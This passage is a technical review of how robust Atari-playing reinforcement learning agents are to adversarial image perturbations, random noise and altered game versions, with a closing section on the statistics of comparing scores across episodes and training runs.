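Sun and colleagues also attacked the trained agents that the SA-DQN and RADIAL groups had released. They used 30-step PGD for every attack and averaged scores over 50 episodes. On Road Runner, the DQN agent trained with RADIAL scored 39,102 without an attack. With a budget of three grey levels, its score depended heavily on the attack method, falling to 35,598 under MinBest with momentum, 18,994 under MaxDiff, 9,808 under MinBest and 1,366 under PA-AD. Oikarinen and colleagues had tested the agent with an attack equivalent to MinBest and reported scores above 10,000.

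Other defended agents kept most of their scores under attack. At one grey level, PA-AD lowered SA-DQN's score on Road Runner by 17%, and no attack noticeably lowered it on Bank Heist. RADIAL's A3C agent lost only 4% on Road Runner at three grey levels, although its clean score was lower than the DQN agents'. The defences therefore had a real effect, but in at least one case the original attack had made it look larger than it was.

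An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. PA-AD adapts by training against the finished agent. For other defences, the attacker may have to change how the gradient is computed. If a filter F cleans each image before the agent acts, the agent follows π(F(s)). The attacker then needs the gradient of the filter and the network together, because the gradient of the network alone ignores the filter's effect. If the filter adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

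Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, tested a defence of this kind in a driving simulator, with a DQN agent that receives 25 numbers instead of an image. The defence passes each attacked observation through three filters and averages the results. One filter adds random noise, another is a small network trained to reconstruct clean observations, and the third keeps only the main patterns in the data. Without an attack, the agent's mean reward in a highway scenario was 30.6. FGSM lowered it to 5.9, and the combined filters raised it to 18.4. In an easier scenario, where cars merge into traffic, the filters raised the mean reward under attack from 2.9 to 11.5, close to the 11.9 the agent earned without an attack.

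Mohan and colleagues compute FGSM on the unfiltered network and apply the filters afterwards, so their results show that the filters weaken an attack that doesn't account for them. It is still unknown whether the filters would stop an attacker who knows about them, which is the case that matters for security. Their tables also don't give the reward with the filters on and no attack, so the filters' effect on reward in normal driving is unknown.

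A simple test for a broken attack is to raise ε. When ε is large enough, the attacker can replace the whole image, so the score of any agent that depends on the screen should fall to about the level of random play. If the score stays high, the attack is probably broken.

### Certified bounds

A certificate proves that no attack within the budget can do more than a certain amount of damage. One kind covers single decisions and can be computed with interval bounds, for example. For a budget of one grey level, SA-DQN had certificates for 100% of its actions on Pong and Freeway, over 98% on Bank Heist and over 47% on Road Runner.

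Even with 98% of decisions certified, up to 90 of the 4,500 decisions in a five-minute episode would lack a certificate, and these could include the decisive ones. If every decision is certified, the attacker cannot change any of them and the score stays the same.

CARRL, a method from 2020, calculates a lower bound on each action's Q value while the agent plays. The bound holds for any true state within ε of the observed one. The agent takes the action with the highest lower bound, so it may give up some expected reward for safety even when nobody is attacking.

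Other methods certify the total reward. They often use randomised smoothing, in which the agent adds its own Gaussian noise of strength σ to every observation before it acts. An attacker's small change then makes little difference, because the noisy images with and without it look much alike. Kumar and colleagues showed in 2021 how to turn this into a guarantee for a whole episode. If the smoothed agent reaches a certain score with probability p when nobody attacks, then under attack it still does so with a probability of at least

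Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and B is the attacker's budget for the whole episode. For p = 0.9, the guarantee is 61% if B equals σ and 24% if B is twice σ. More noise gives a stronger guarantee for the same p, but it also makes the game harder to see, so p itself falls. The guarantee applies only to the agent that plays with the noise.

The budget B is hard to compare with ε because it is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes over the episode. Changing all 28,224 inputs by one grey level requires B = 0.66 (168/255) for one decision and about 44 for 4,500 decisions. A certificate for B = 1 therefore covers such a change for only two decisions, far too few to cover an attack like PGD, whose budget is renewed at every decision.

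Work on certificates continues. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend earlier methods from the average reward to a measure that also penalises variation, which is approximately

mean + (β/2) · variance,

with β below zero. With β = −0.01, a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 give a value of 98. Li and colleagues found that training agents to avoid risk generally raised the reward they could certify, especially for large budgets, but that too much caution lowered it again. They experimented on environments from OpenAI Gym and on a problem of when to replace a machine. Their budget also covers the whole episode, and their method excludes the per-pixel limit that most Atari attacks use.

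### Random noise

Random noise tests an agent's reliability under faults, such as a bad camera, that do not target its weak points. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) added normally distributed noise of increasing strength to the observations of agents trained with seven algorithms. All the agents used the convolutional layers of the Nature-CNN, and each algorithm was trained three times on each game.

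Agents that learn a policy directly, such as A2C, lost a smaller share of their clean score than agents that learn Q values. But the Q-value agents scored better overall. This makes the result hard to interpret, because an agent with a simple strategy has less performance to lose. In Seaquest, for example, A2C agents dived to the bottom and shot fish until they ran out of oxygen, which probably requires less detailed vision than surfacing for air in time. Such and colleagues acknowledged the problem and planned to repeat the test with agents of similar skill. Their 13 games do not include Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man or Space Invaders.

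Robustness to attacks does not guarantee robustness to noise. When Sun and colleagues randomly moved each pixel up or down by three grey levels, the RADIAL DQN agent's score on Road Runner fell from 39,102 to 23,766, a loss of 39%. The same agent's score did not fall under MinQ, an attack that tries to make the agent choose the action with the lowest Q value.

Noise can also interfere with learning. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) studied agents that receive an extra reward for exploring. Such an agent can get stuck watching something unpredictable, such as television static, because each observation is new. Hou and colleagues added two idle actions to each Atari game. In the noisy version, choosing an idle action replaced the agent's observation with a random photograph.

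Their own method rewards the agent when its predictions improve, and predictions of static cannot improve. With the noise, its score fell by 3.9% on Space Invaders and rose by 0.3% on Ms. Pac-Man. EME, which rewards novelty and had the best score on Space Invaders without the noise, lost 100% of its score on that game when the noise was added. These agents trained with the noise and could avoid it by not choosing the idle actions. The experiment therefore mainly tests exploration and gives very little evidence of how a trained agent would cope with noise it could not avoid.

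### Comparing the protocols

Fujimoto and colleagues ran one of the few tests that include all three games. They downloaded trained A2C and PPO agents for nine Atari games and ran the same agent with and without an attack from identical seeds. Each agent played 100 games, and they applied FGSM from the 50th onwards. The attack generally lowered scores, most clearly at ε ≥ 0.5.

Fujimoto and colleagues do not state the scale of ε. If white is 1, then an ε of 0.5 is 127.5 grey levels, enough to ruin the picture for a person too, and these agents would be extraordinarily robust. If white is 255, it is half a grey level, which is comparable to the budgets of Sun and colleagues, and the agents' robustness would be ordinary.

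They conclude that A2C is more robust than PPO under constant attack, with large differences on Space Invaders and Q*bert. But they measure robustness by the reward lost, and PPO had more to lose because its score without an attack was higher in every game. The ten seeds vary only how the trained agents play, so the comparison doesn't show how other training runs would have turned out. In Asteroids and Road Runner, the A2C agent's returns did not fall at all, which may mean that the attack failed or that the agent had little skill to lose.

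The table compares the attack tests on Atari.

| Test | Games | Agents | ε in grey levels | Attacks | Episodes per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders | DQN, TRPO and A3C with the Nature-CNN | Several, including 0.26 | FGSM, white-box and black-box | 10 |
| Sun and colleagues, undefended | Alien, Boxing, Breakout, Freeway, Pong, Road Runner, Seaquest, Tutankham | DQN and A2C with the Nature-CNN | 0.05 to 1.3 | Up to five earlier attacks, PA-AD | 1,000 |
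| Sun and colleagues, released defences | Bank Heist, Road Runner | SA-DQN, RADIAL | 1 and 3 | Four earlier attacks and PA-AD, with 30-step PGD | 50 |
| Sun and colleagues, defended A2C | Bank Heist | A2C with five kinds of training | 1 and 3 | MinBest, MaxDiff, SA-RL, PA-AD | 50 |
| Fujimoto and colleagues | Nine, including Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders | Downloaded A2C and PPO | Scale not stated | FGSM | About 50 attacked games for each of ten seeds |

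The main results for SA-DQN and RADIAL come from Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist and Road Runner. The BARReL paper tested its own defence on three different games, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. SA-DQN and RADIAL also simplify the task by giving the agent one frame instead of four, which leaves the attacker 7,056 numbers to change instead of 28,224. SA-DQN has only six actions, or four on Pong, compared with 18 and six in Sun and colleagues' ordinary settings. Having fewer inputs and actions makes an agent easier to defend. A single frame also doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so the same settings could make Breakout much harder to play.

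The choice of game can matter as much as the defence. Under PA-AD, Sun and colleagues' undefended A2C agent kept 12% of its score on Breakout with a budget of an eighth of a grey level, while their undefended agent on Bank Heist kept 36% with a budget eight times as large. Because the Bank Heist agent was already much harder to attack, a defence's score on that game does not predict its score on Breakout.

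## Changing the game itself

Researchers can change the game itself, for example by recolouring the ball in Breakout or giving Ms. Pac-Man a new maze, instead of disturbing the picture. They take an agent trained on the original game, run it on this task variation without further training and compare its scores on the two versions.

### Altering a game without its source code

The source code of the games is proprietary, so researchers cannot simply edit the rules. The easiest alternative is to use variations that the original programmers put on the cartridge. Space Invaders, for example, has a mode in which the shields move from side to side. Machado and colleagues made such modes and the console's difficulty switches available in the ALE in 2018. To test an agent on moving shields, a researcher loads the game, chooses that mode from the supported list and resets the emulator. The ALE then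 simulates pressing the console's select switch until the game reaches that mode, and the agent plays as usual.

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling used these modes in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018). They trained DQN agents on one mode of a game, tested them on others, and found that the agents had specialised in the training mode. The agents learned more general features with two standard remedies for overfitting, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and a penalty on large weights. These agents are old, but newer ones fail in similar ways.

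Built-in modes limit researchers to the changes that the game's programmers included. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) makes new changes by overwriting the console's working memory while the game runs. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars. HackAtari writes 0 into each cell, so the game draws every car in black.

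Finding the right cell can take trial and error. In Pong, two cells hold the position of the opponent's paddle, but the game overwrites one of them at the next step, so only changing the other has an effect. Changing behaviour also requires extra logic. In a version of Pong called Lazy Enemy, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. At each step, the code compares the ball's position with its previous one, and while the ball is travelling towards the agent, the code keeps writing the opponent's old position back into memory. HackAtari had 50 variations of 16 games in 2024 and more than 224 variations of over 33 games a year later.

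Another option is to rewrite the game from scratch. Foley, Tosch, Clary and Jensen did this for several Atari games, including Breakout, in *Toybox* (2018). A researcher can stop a Toybox game, export its complete state as text, edit the text and continue from the edited state. To test whether an agent can finish a nearly empty wall, the researcher exports a Breakout state, deletes all the bricks but one and counts how often the agent hits the last brick. A rewritten game may differ from the original in small ways, so the agent's clean score should also come from the rewritten version.

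Researchers can also replace the game's background. In Breakout, a program can replace the black background pixels in each frame with the matching pixels from an ordinary video. The bricks, ball and paddle stay the same, and the frame then goes through the usual preprocessing. *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pineau, 2018) proposed tests with natural backgrounds because agents trained in very simple simulations often fail outside them. The new background never changes the right action, but it can make the game harder to see. In a greyscale image, the ball disappears wherever the video behind it is equally bright.

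### Why test agents on easier games

An agent has learned a shortcut if it relies on a cue that accompanied the right action in training but doesn't make that action right. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent keeps its paddle level with the ball, so an agent can infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. This works until the opponent behaves differently. Maps of the pixels that influence the network don't reveal the shortcut, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that tracked the ball.

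Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that researchers can expose shortcuts only by making games easier. An agent may fail on a harder version only because of the added difficulty. But if it fails on a version where people score at least as well as before, difficulty can't explain the failure, so the agent must have been relying on a shortcut in the original game.

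Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games, with one to four variations of each. The total number of variations is 30 in the main text but 32 in a figure caption and in the appendix's list. The pixel-based agents used six algorithms: DQN, C51, PPO, IMPALA and two newer relatives of DQN, M-DQN and i-DQN. C51 agents were available for only 12 of the games. They trained the PPO agents themselves and downloaded the others. They state that all the agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, with sticky actions.

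Each score is the interquartile mean of 30 episodes. The appendix lists ten episodes for each of three seeds, but a figure caption describes three separately trained agents with 30 episodes each. Only separately trained agents would show how much the results vary between training runs.

To compare games, Blüml and colleagues calculate

performance change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

where M is the agent's score on the original game, R is the random-play score, and M′ and R′ are the same scores on the variation. A change of −100% means that the agent has lost everything it had gained over random play. For an agent that beats random play on the original, adding 100% gives the share of learned play it retained, as in the earlier sections, except that random play now has its own score on each version.

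### The human study

Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 of the games and one variation of each. Each participant practised the original version of one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played its variation for 15 minutes. They received £7, plus up to £3 for high scores. The main text gives both 128 and 134 as the number of participants. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, an average of between eight and nine per game.

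People scored higher on 13 of the 15 variations, slightly lower on Bank Heist and clearly lower on Ms. Pac-Man. The agents' scores mostly fell, often to about the level of random play. In one version of Freeway all the cars stand still, which Blüml and colleagues say makes crossing trivial. People's mean score doubled from 18 to 36, while DQN's fell from 27 to 0 and PPO's from 31 to 8. The agents may have learned to wait for cars to pass, which would keep them waiting when the cars don't move.

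The rises in the human scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because everyone played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, which may explain some of the improvement. Starting half the participants on the variation would have separated the two effects. The sample information page in the appendix also describes the change ("All cars are stopped"), whereas an agent gets no description.

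A variation can also change how many points the game awards. In a variation of Asterix, people's mean score rose from 1,358 to 20,384, but the random-play score also rose, from 219 to 2,063. Random play cannot become more skilful, so the variation must award more points for the same quality of play. Subtracting the random-play score does not correct for this.

### Results on the three games

The table shows the scores of people, random play and five of the algorithms on all the variations of Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. C51 is missing because its agents were available only for Breakout.

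| Game and variation | Random | People | DQN | M-DQN | i-DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, original | 1.3 | 8.4 | 123 | 284 | 259 | 391 | 303 |
| All bricks red | 0.9 | – | 144 | 261 | 103 | 413 | 247 |
| Ball and paddle red | 1.0 | 10.3 | 4 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 76 |
| Space Invaders, original | 138 | 238 | 4,173 | 6,183 | 3,225 | 1,406 | 11,514 |
| Shields moved 1 pixel | 118 | – | 1,314 | 2,863 | 3,853 | 1,533 | 10,415 |
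| Shields moved 3 pixels | 126 | 287 | 475 | 820 | 1,037 | 1,158 | 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, original | 244 | 997 | 4,232 | 3,961 | 3,667 | 7,225 | 3,652 |
| Maze setting 1 | 202 | 674 | 602 | 1,412 | 328 | 357 | 631 |
| Maze setting 2 | 232 | – | 333 | 432 | 408 | 326 | 786 |
| Maze setting 3 | 188 | – | 356 | 231 | 176 | 347 | 738 |

The shares of learned play retained, calculated from these scores, are as follows.

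| Variation | People | DQN | M-DQN | i-DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, red bricks | – | 118% | 92% | 40% | 106% | 82% |
| Breakout, red ball and paddle | 132% | 2% | 5% | 3% | 1% | 25% |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 1 pixel | – | 30% | 45% | 121% | 112% | 91% |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 161% | 9% | 11% | 30% | 81% | 71% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, maze setting 1 | 63% | 10% | 33% | 4% | 2% | 13% |

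In Breakout, recolouring the ball and paddle ruined the play of every agent except IMPALA, which still lost three-quarters of its learned play. The recoloured game is no harder for a person, but the ball is fainter in the agents' greyscale images if its new shade is closer to the black background. The scores alone can't show whether the agents relied on one exact shade or could no longer see the ball well. Measuring the ball's brightness in the final 84-by-84 image would help to tell which explanation is right.

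Shifting the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels moves them about 1.6 pixels in the network's input. Blüml and colleagues note that people often don't notice such a shift, but DQN and M-DQN lost around 90% of their learned performance and i-DQN lost 70%. One possible explanation is the Nature-CNN's flattening step, which gives every screen position its own weights. However, moving the shields also slightly changes where the cannon is safe. An agent that has learned to shelter at one exact spot could be hit there, even if it recognised the shields perfectly.

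The smaller differences in Space Invaders are uncertain. IMPALA's 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 5,439 to 19,878 on the original game and from 4,306 to 13,849 with the shields moved three pixels. PPO's intervals also overlap. PPO had the lowest score of the five on the original game, so its score had the least room to fall.

The people were beginners, which limits what we can conclude from their results. In Breakout they averaged 8 points, against the expert score of 30.5 quoted by Blüml and colleagues, and in Space Invaders they beat random play by only 100 points. A gain of 49 points on the variation is enough to produce the 161% in the table. These players had little skill for a change to disrupt, so a fairer comparison would use people who had practised long enough to play well.

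### Ms. Pac-Man as the exception

On Ms. Pac-Man, people lost 37% of their above-random score in the new maze, so it does not meet Blüml and colleagues' definition of a simplification, although they count it among their 15. The agents lost between 67% and 98%, but part of that loss could come from the maze being harder for everyone. A drop in score on this variation therefore cannot prove that an agent learned a shortcut.

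Blüml and colleagues suggest that the participants were tired, since most scores had already fallen slightly between practice and the first test, and that they had learned safe routes that did not exist in the new maze. The second explanation is awkward for their argument, because a person who memorises a route through one maze has made much the same mistake as the agents.

The fall in the human scores is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap, running from 518 to 1,492 in the original maze and from 305 to 1,206 in the new one. In the 2024 HackAtari paper, where at least three people played each game, the mean human score on Ms. Pac-Man rose from 4,592 to 6,149 when the maze changed, but the standard deviations were larger than that rise.

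The same paper includes a better check on difficulty. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents for 10 million frames on the original games and tested them on variations, then trained new agents directly on the variations. If the new agents play well, the variation is not too hard for the algorithm, and the first agents' low scores show a failure to transfer what they learned.

| Game and variation | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on variation | Trained and tested on variation | Random play on variation |
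|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 135 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 109 |
| Pong, Lazy Enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −20.1 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | −10.8 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PPO learned the new maze about as well as the original one. On the new maze, agents trained on the original beat random play by only 15% as much as agents trained on the new one. The original agents therefore did poorly because their skill was tied to the old layout, not because the new maze was harder to learn. These agents trained briefly and played much worse than the 2025 agents, so the check is worth repeating with stronger ones.

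### Does failing an easier game prove a shortcut?

Training new agents on a modified game can show whether the original agents failed because they relied on shortcuts or because the game became harder, which weakens the claim that only easier games can separate the two. In one-armed Boxing, people's mean score fell from 0.6 to −12.8, so Blüml and colleagues' criterion would exclude this variant. But PPO agents trained on it scored 82.2, which shows that the agents trained on the original game, who scored 1.9, failed to transfer. The human test remains useful when training new agents is impractical, but it measures difficulty for people rather than for agents.

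Kangaroo shows why a game that is easier for people may not be easier for an agent. The player climbs to a baby kangaroo at the top of the screen while monkeys attack, and earns points for punching them. When the 2024 study removed the monkeys and falling coconuts, people could walk safely to the baby, and their mean score rose from 2,344 to 12,200. PPO scored nothing, even when trained on this version from the start. An agent that explores by trying random actions needs some early points to learn from, and removing the monkeys removes the easiest ones.

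Agents trained on the original Kangaroo had learned to punch monkeys instead of rescuing the baby. Punching monkeys earned points in the original game, and the variation removed those points. Blüml and colleagues are right that such an agent has not learned what a person would call the aim of the game, but this is a different fault from relying on a misleading visual cue.

An agent that uses no shortcut can also score lower because the changed game looks unfamiliar. A network trained on one set of images may give nearly arbitrary outputs for images unlike any of them. To show that an agent uses a particular cue, researchers have to change that cue and keep everything else as similar as possible. The Lazy Enemy version of Pong comes closest to this. The suspected cue is the opponent, and when it stopped following the ball in the 2025 tests, DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18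 to −15. PPO can learn to play this version well, so difficulty doesn't explain the drop. Delfosse and colleagues also cite earlier work in which agents couldn't catch the ball when the opponent was hidden.

Together, the experiments provide strong evidence that agents trained on a single version of an Atari game often fail when the game changes slightly, and good evidence of a shortcut in Pong. For Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, the experiments show that the learned skill is narrow but not which cue it depends on.

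### Why IMPALA lost less

IMPALA was the only pixel-based algorithm whose average score over all the variations stayed above the human reference, but it still lost more than half of its learned play on 10 of the 15 games in the human study. Those 10 include Bowling, where IMPALA had no learned play to lose because it scored 45 on the original game, below the 63 for random play.

On these three games, IMPALA's advantage depends on the variation. It did much better than the other agents with the red ball and paddle in Breakout, but in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze it kept only 13% of its learned play, while M-DQN kept 33%.

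Blüml and colleagues suggest that the result may arise because the IMPALA algorithm corrects for slightly outdated data, collects data from many copies of the game and makes smoother updates. But the IMPALA agents also used the deeper residual IMPALA-CNN, while all the others used the Nature-CNN, according to the main text. Because the algorithm and network changed together, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

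The appendix describes the PPO agents' network as IMPALA-style. If that is correct, PPO and IMPALA had similar networks, and the network alone cannot explain why PPO kept 1% of its learned play with the red ball and paddle while IMPALA kept 25%. The IMPALA agents also came from another group and ran in different emulator software, and either difference could have contributed to the gap.

The direct test would be to train each algorithm with each network several times, using the same settings, and then run all four kinds of agent on the same variations. Truong and colleagues trained these four combinations on their JavaScript games but did not test them on altered versions.

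### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

Object-centric agents receive information about the objects on the screen, such as their positions and sizes, instead of the full picture. Some work from a simplified image and others from a list of numbers. If the list leaves out colour, recolouring an object cannot affect the agent, as long as the object detector still works.

In Breakout, one group of PPO agents received binary masks, which are images that mark where the objects are. These agents scored 259 on the original game and 256 with the red ball and paddle, while the pixel-based PPO agents fell from 391 to 4. The masks did not help with a new layout. In the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, PPO agents given masks fell from 4,227 to 548.

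Blüml and colleagues report the smallest overall drop, about 20%, for SCoBots, which choose actions from readable descriptions of objects and their relations. The versions that use a decision tree lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. However, two of the object-centric agents scored only 38 and 21 on Breakout, with or without the recolouring. In the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, one of them scored 210 with a confidence interval from 210 to 210, which suggests that it ate the same few pellets in nearly every episode and then got stuck.

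### What agents attend to in Breakout

If researchers could tell which objects an agent relies on, they could predict which changes would hurt its performance. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on four Atari games, including all three discussed here. They trained ten agents per game with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns. All the agents had the same network, with the Nature-CNN's layer sizes.

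To measure attention, Beylier and colleagues worked backwards from the network's output. At each layer, they divided a unit's contribution to the output among the inputs that had produced it, until every pixel had a relevance score. They added up the scores of the pixels in each object and averaged the totals over 50 screens. They used the same screens throughout training, so any change in the result came from the network's weights.

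In Breakout, all the agents soon shifted their attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, even before their scores improved much. DQN and QR-DQN later returned to the bricks, which received about 60% of their attention, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. The final attention profiles also differed clearly between algorithms in Space Invaders, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. Each algorithm had its own hyperparameters, which may account for some of the differences.

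Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks and measured

(score with recoloured bricks − original score) / original score

over ten episodes per agent, at intervals of a million training steps. DQN and QR-DQN came close to −1, a complete loss, while A2C and PPO stayed near 0. As a control, they altered the score display and the wall above the bricks, covering a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any of the algorithms, so the damage came from changing the bricks in particular.

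They suspected that the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which DQN and QR-DQN learn, was partly responsible because it lets an agent learn repeatedly from rare brick patterns. To test this, they trained more agents with buffers of 100 to a million steps, three for each size. With larger buffers, attention to the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with the new colours. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison between algorithms because it changes only one setting, although a smaller buffer also affects learning in other ways.

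DQN did not show the same weakness in the 2025 HackAtari results. With all the bricks red, its score rose from 123 to 144, and M-DQN lost only 8% of its learned play. Of the three DQN-type agents in the tables above, only i-DQN lost a large share of it. The two studies used different trained agents and may have used shades that differ in brightness after conversion to grey. Running both studies' DQN agents on the same recoloured bricks would show whether the difference comes from the agents or the colours.

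## Variance across episodes and training runs

Chance may explain part of the disagreement over how well DQN plays Breakout when the bricks are recoloured, because separately trained agents play differently and each agent's score varies between episodes. A robustness paper has to show that the gap between its defended agent and its baseline is larger than these two kinds of variation alone would produce.

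### The variance of a mean score

A trained agent's score varies between episodes because of sticky actions, random starts or a policy that draws its actions at random, as PPO's does. Let σ(episode) be the standard deviation of these scores around the agent's own average. Agents from separate training runs also have different averages, and σ(run) is the standard deviation of those averages. If a researcher trains S agents with one method and plays E episodes with each, the variance of the overall mean is

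σ²(run)/S + σ²(episode)/(S·E).

Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured mean and the mean over infinitely many runs. Playing more episodes per agent shrinks only the second term. The table shows the standard error for a Breakout agent if σ(episode) is 100 points and σ(run) is 50.

| Runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
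| 1 | 100 | 100 | 51.0 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 29.4 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 16.1 |

Increasing the number of episodes from 100 to 10,000 with one agent lowers the standard error by only one point, whereas spreading the original 100 episodes over ten agents lowers it by 63%.

Current benchmarks use few runs. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared robust algorithms on control tasks with five training seeds and 20 episodes per condition, the design in the fourth row. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) uses three seeds for single-agent tasks and five for multi-agent tasks, as a compromise between rigour and the amount of computation.

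Test episodes are much cheaper than training runs. If one run costs c times as much as one episode, the most precise result for a fixed budget comes from playing

E = √c · σ(episode)/σ(run)

episodes per agent and spending the rest on more runs. A run of 200 million frames is as long as about 11,000 five-minute episodes, which gives E ≈ 210 in the example above. If an iterative attack makes each episode 30 times as expensive, E falls to about 38.

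To estimate σ(run), researchers have to remove the episode noise that remains in each agent's mean:

σ²(run) ≈ variance of the run means − σ²(episode)/E.

Suppose five agents average 170, 190, 205, 225 and 260 points. The variance of these means is 1,188. With 100 episodes per agent, episode noise accounts for 100 of that, so σ(run) is about 33. With ten episodes per agent, it accounts for 1,000, and σ(run) is about 14. How much the agents appear to differ therefore depends on the number of episodes behind each average.

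*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) found that the variance from using a limited number of test episodes was small compared with the variance between training runs. That study used simulated robots, and the ratio can differ on Atari.

### Ten agents for each algorithm and game

Clary and colleagues measured variation across both episodes and training runs on Atari. They trained agents with A2C, ACKTR (a related algorithm) and PPO on Beam Rider, Breakout, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each of the 15 combinations of algorithm and game, they trained ten agents with different seeds and recorded the final scores of 100 games per agent, or 15,000 games in all. They did not use sticky actions.

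On Breakout, PPO's mean score was 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2. Its individual scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first wall, which is worth 432 points. The small standard error is compatible with this wide range because it describes the uncertainty of the mean, while the standard deviation describes the spread of single scores. The two are related by

standard error = standard deviation / √n

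for n independent scores. With 1,000 scores, a standard error of 3.2 implies a standard deviation of about 101 points. A reader who mistook 3.2 for the standard deviation would think that PPO scored between 200 and 220 in nearly every game.

The published standard error of 3.2 also assumes that the 1,000 games are independent, although they come from only ten agents. If the standard deviation between training runs, σ(run), were 30, the standard error for PPO as a method would be about 10, three times the published figure.

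When Clary and colleagues combined the Space Invaders scores of all ten agents, the distribution had two peaks. A mean over a few runs then depends heavily on how many agents fall into each group. Suppose that half of all training runs produce agents that average 600 points and half produce agents that average 1,200. A researcher who trains three agents has a one-in-four chance of getting all three from the same group. In comparisons between three baseline agents and three with a useless defence, the defended agents will appear at least 400 points better 11% of the time.

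A2C's scores on Q*bert also had two peaks, but here the same agent produced both high and low scores. The mean was 2,425.4, with a standard error of 53.8, and scores near the mean were among the rarest. ACKTR and PPO showed no such pattern on Q*bert, so Clary and colleagues doubt that the game caused it. In another of their examples, all ten agents had similar score distributions, but testing each agent on only a few games could have made them look different.

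Clary and colleagues recommend playing many episodes with each trained agent and publishing the distribution of scores. This requires no further training and would show whether a lower mean under attack comes from slightly worse play in every episode or from complete failure in some.

### How many episodes and runs a comparison needs

To compare two agents, a researcher needs enough episodes to distinguish a real difference δ from chance. If both agents have the same standard deviation σ, the approximate number of episodes for each is

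n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/δ² = 15.7 · σ²/δ².

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ, a probability known as the test's power.

For PPO on Breakout, a 20% difference is 42 points. With σ = 101, detecting it takes about 90 episodes per agent. Halving the difference to 10% quadruples that number to about 365. With ten episodes per agent, as in the attack tests by Huang and colleagues, the smallest difference detectable with the same reliability would be 127 points, or 60% of PPO's mean.

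The number of episodes needed also depends on the game. If the spreads that Nikulin and colleagues reported for the Nature-CNN are standard deviations, detecting a 20% difference takes about 45 episodes per agent on Breakout and about 345 on Space Invaders.

These calculations apply to two particular agents. A claim that one training method is better than another must also account for σ(run). Even with unlimited episodes, detecting the 42-point difference on Breakout would require 9 runs per method if σ(run) were 30, and 23 if it were 50. The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is this small, because it treats σ as known.

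### Welch's t-test and bootstrap intervals

Welch's t-test compares two means without assuming that the two groups vary equally. To compare methods, the researcher first averages each agent's episodes, so that every training run contributes one number. The test then calculates

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂),

where x̄ is the mean over runs, s the standard deviation between them and N their number. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. It comes from a t-distribution, whose tails are wider when there are fewer runs. Entering 100 episodes from one agent as if they were 100 runs would make the denominator far too small.

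*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives an example comparing two versions of DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions such as forces. The task was HalfCheetah, in which the agent makes a simulated two-legged body run. Five runs of each version gave mean scores of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The second mean was 39% higher, but the difference of 1,382, with a standard error of 745, was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (t = 1.85, p ≈ 0.10). Colas and colleagues calculated a 51% chance of missing a real difference of this size with five runs per version and a 19% chance with ten. When they collected ten runs of each, the difference was significant.

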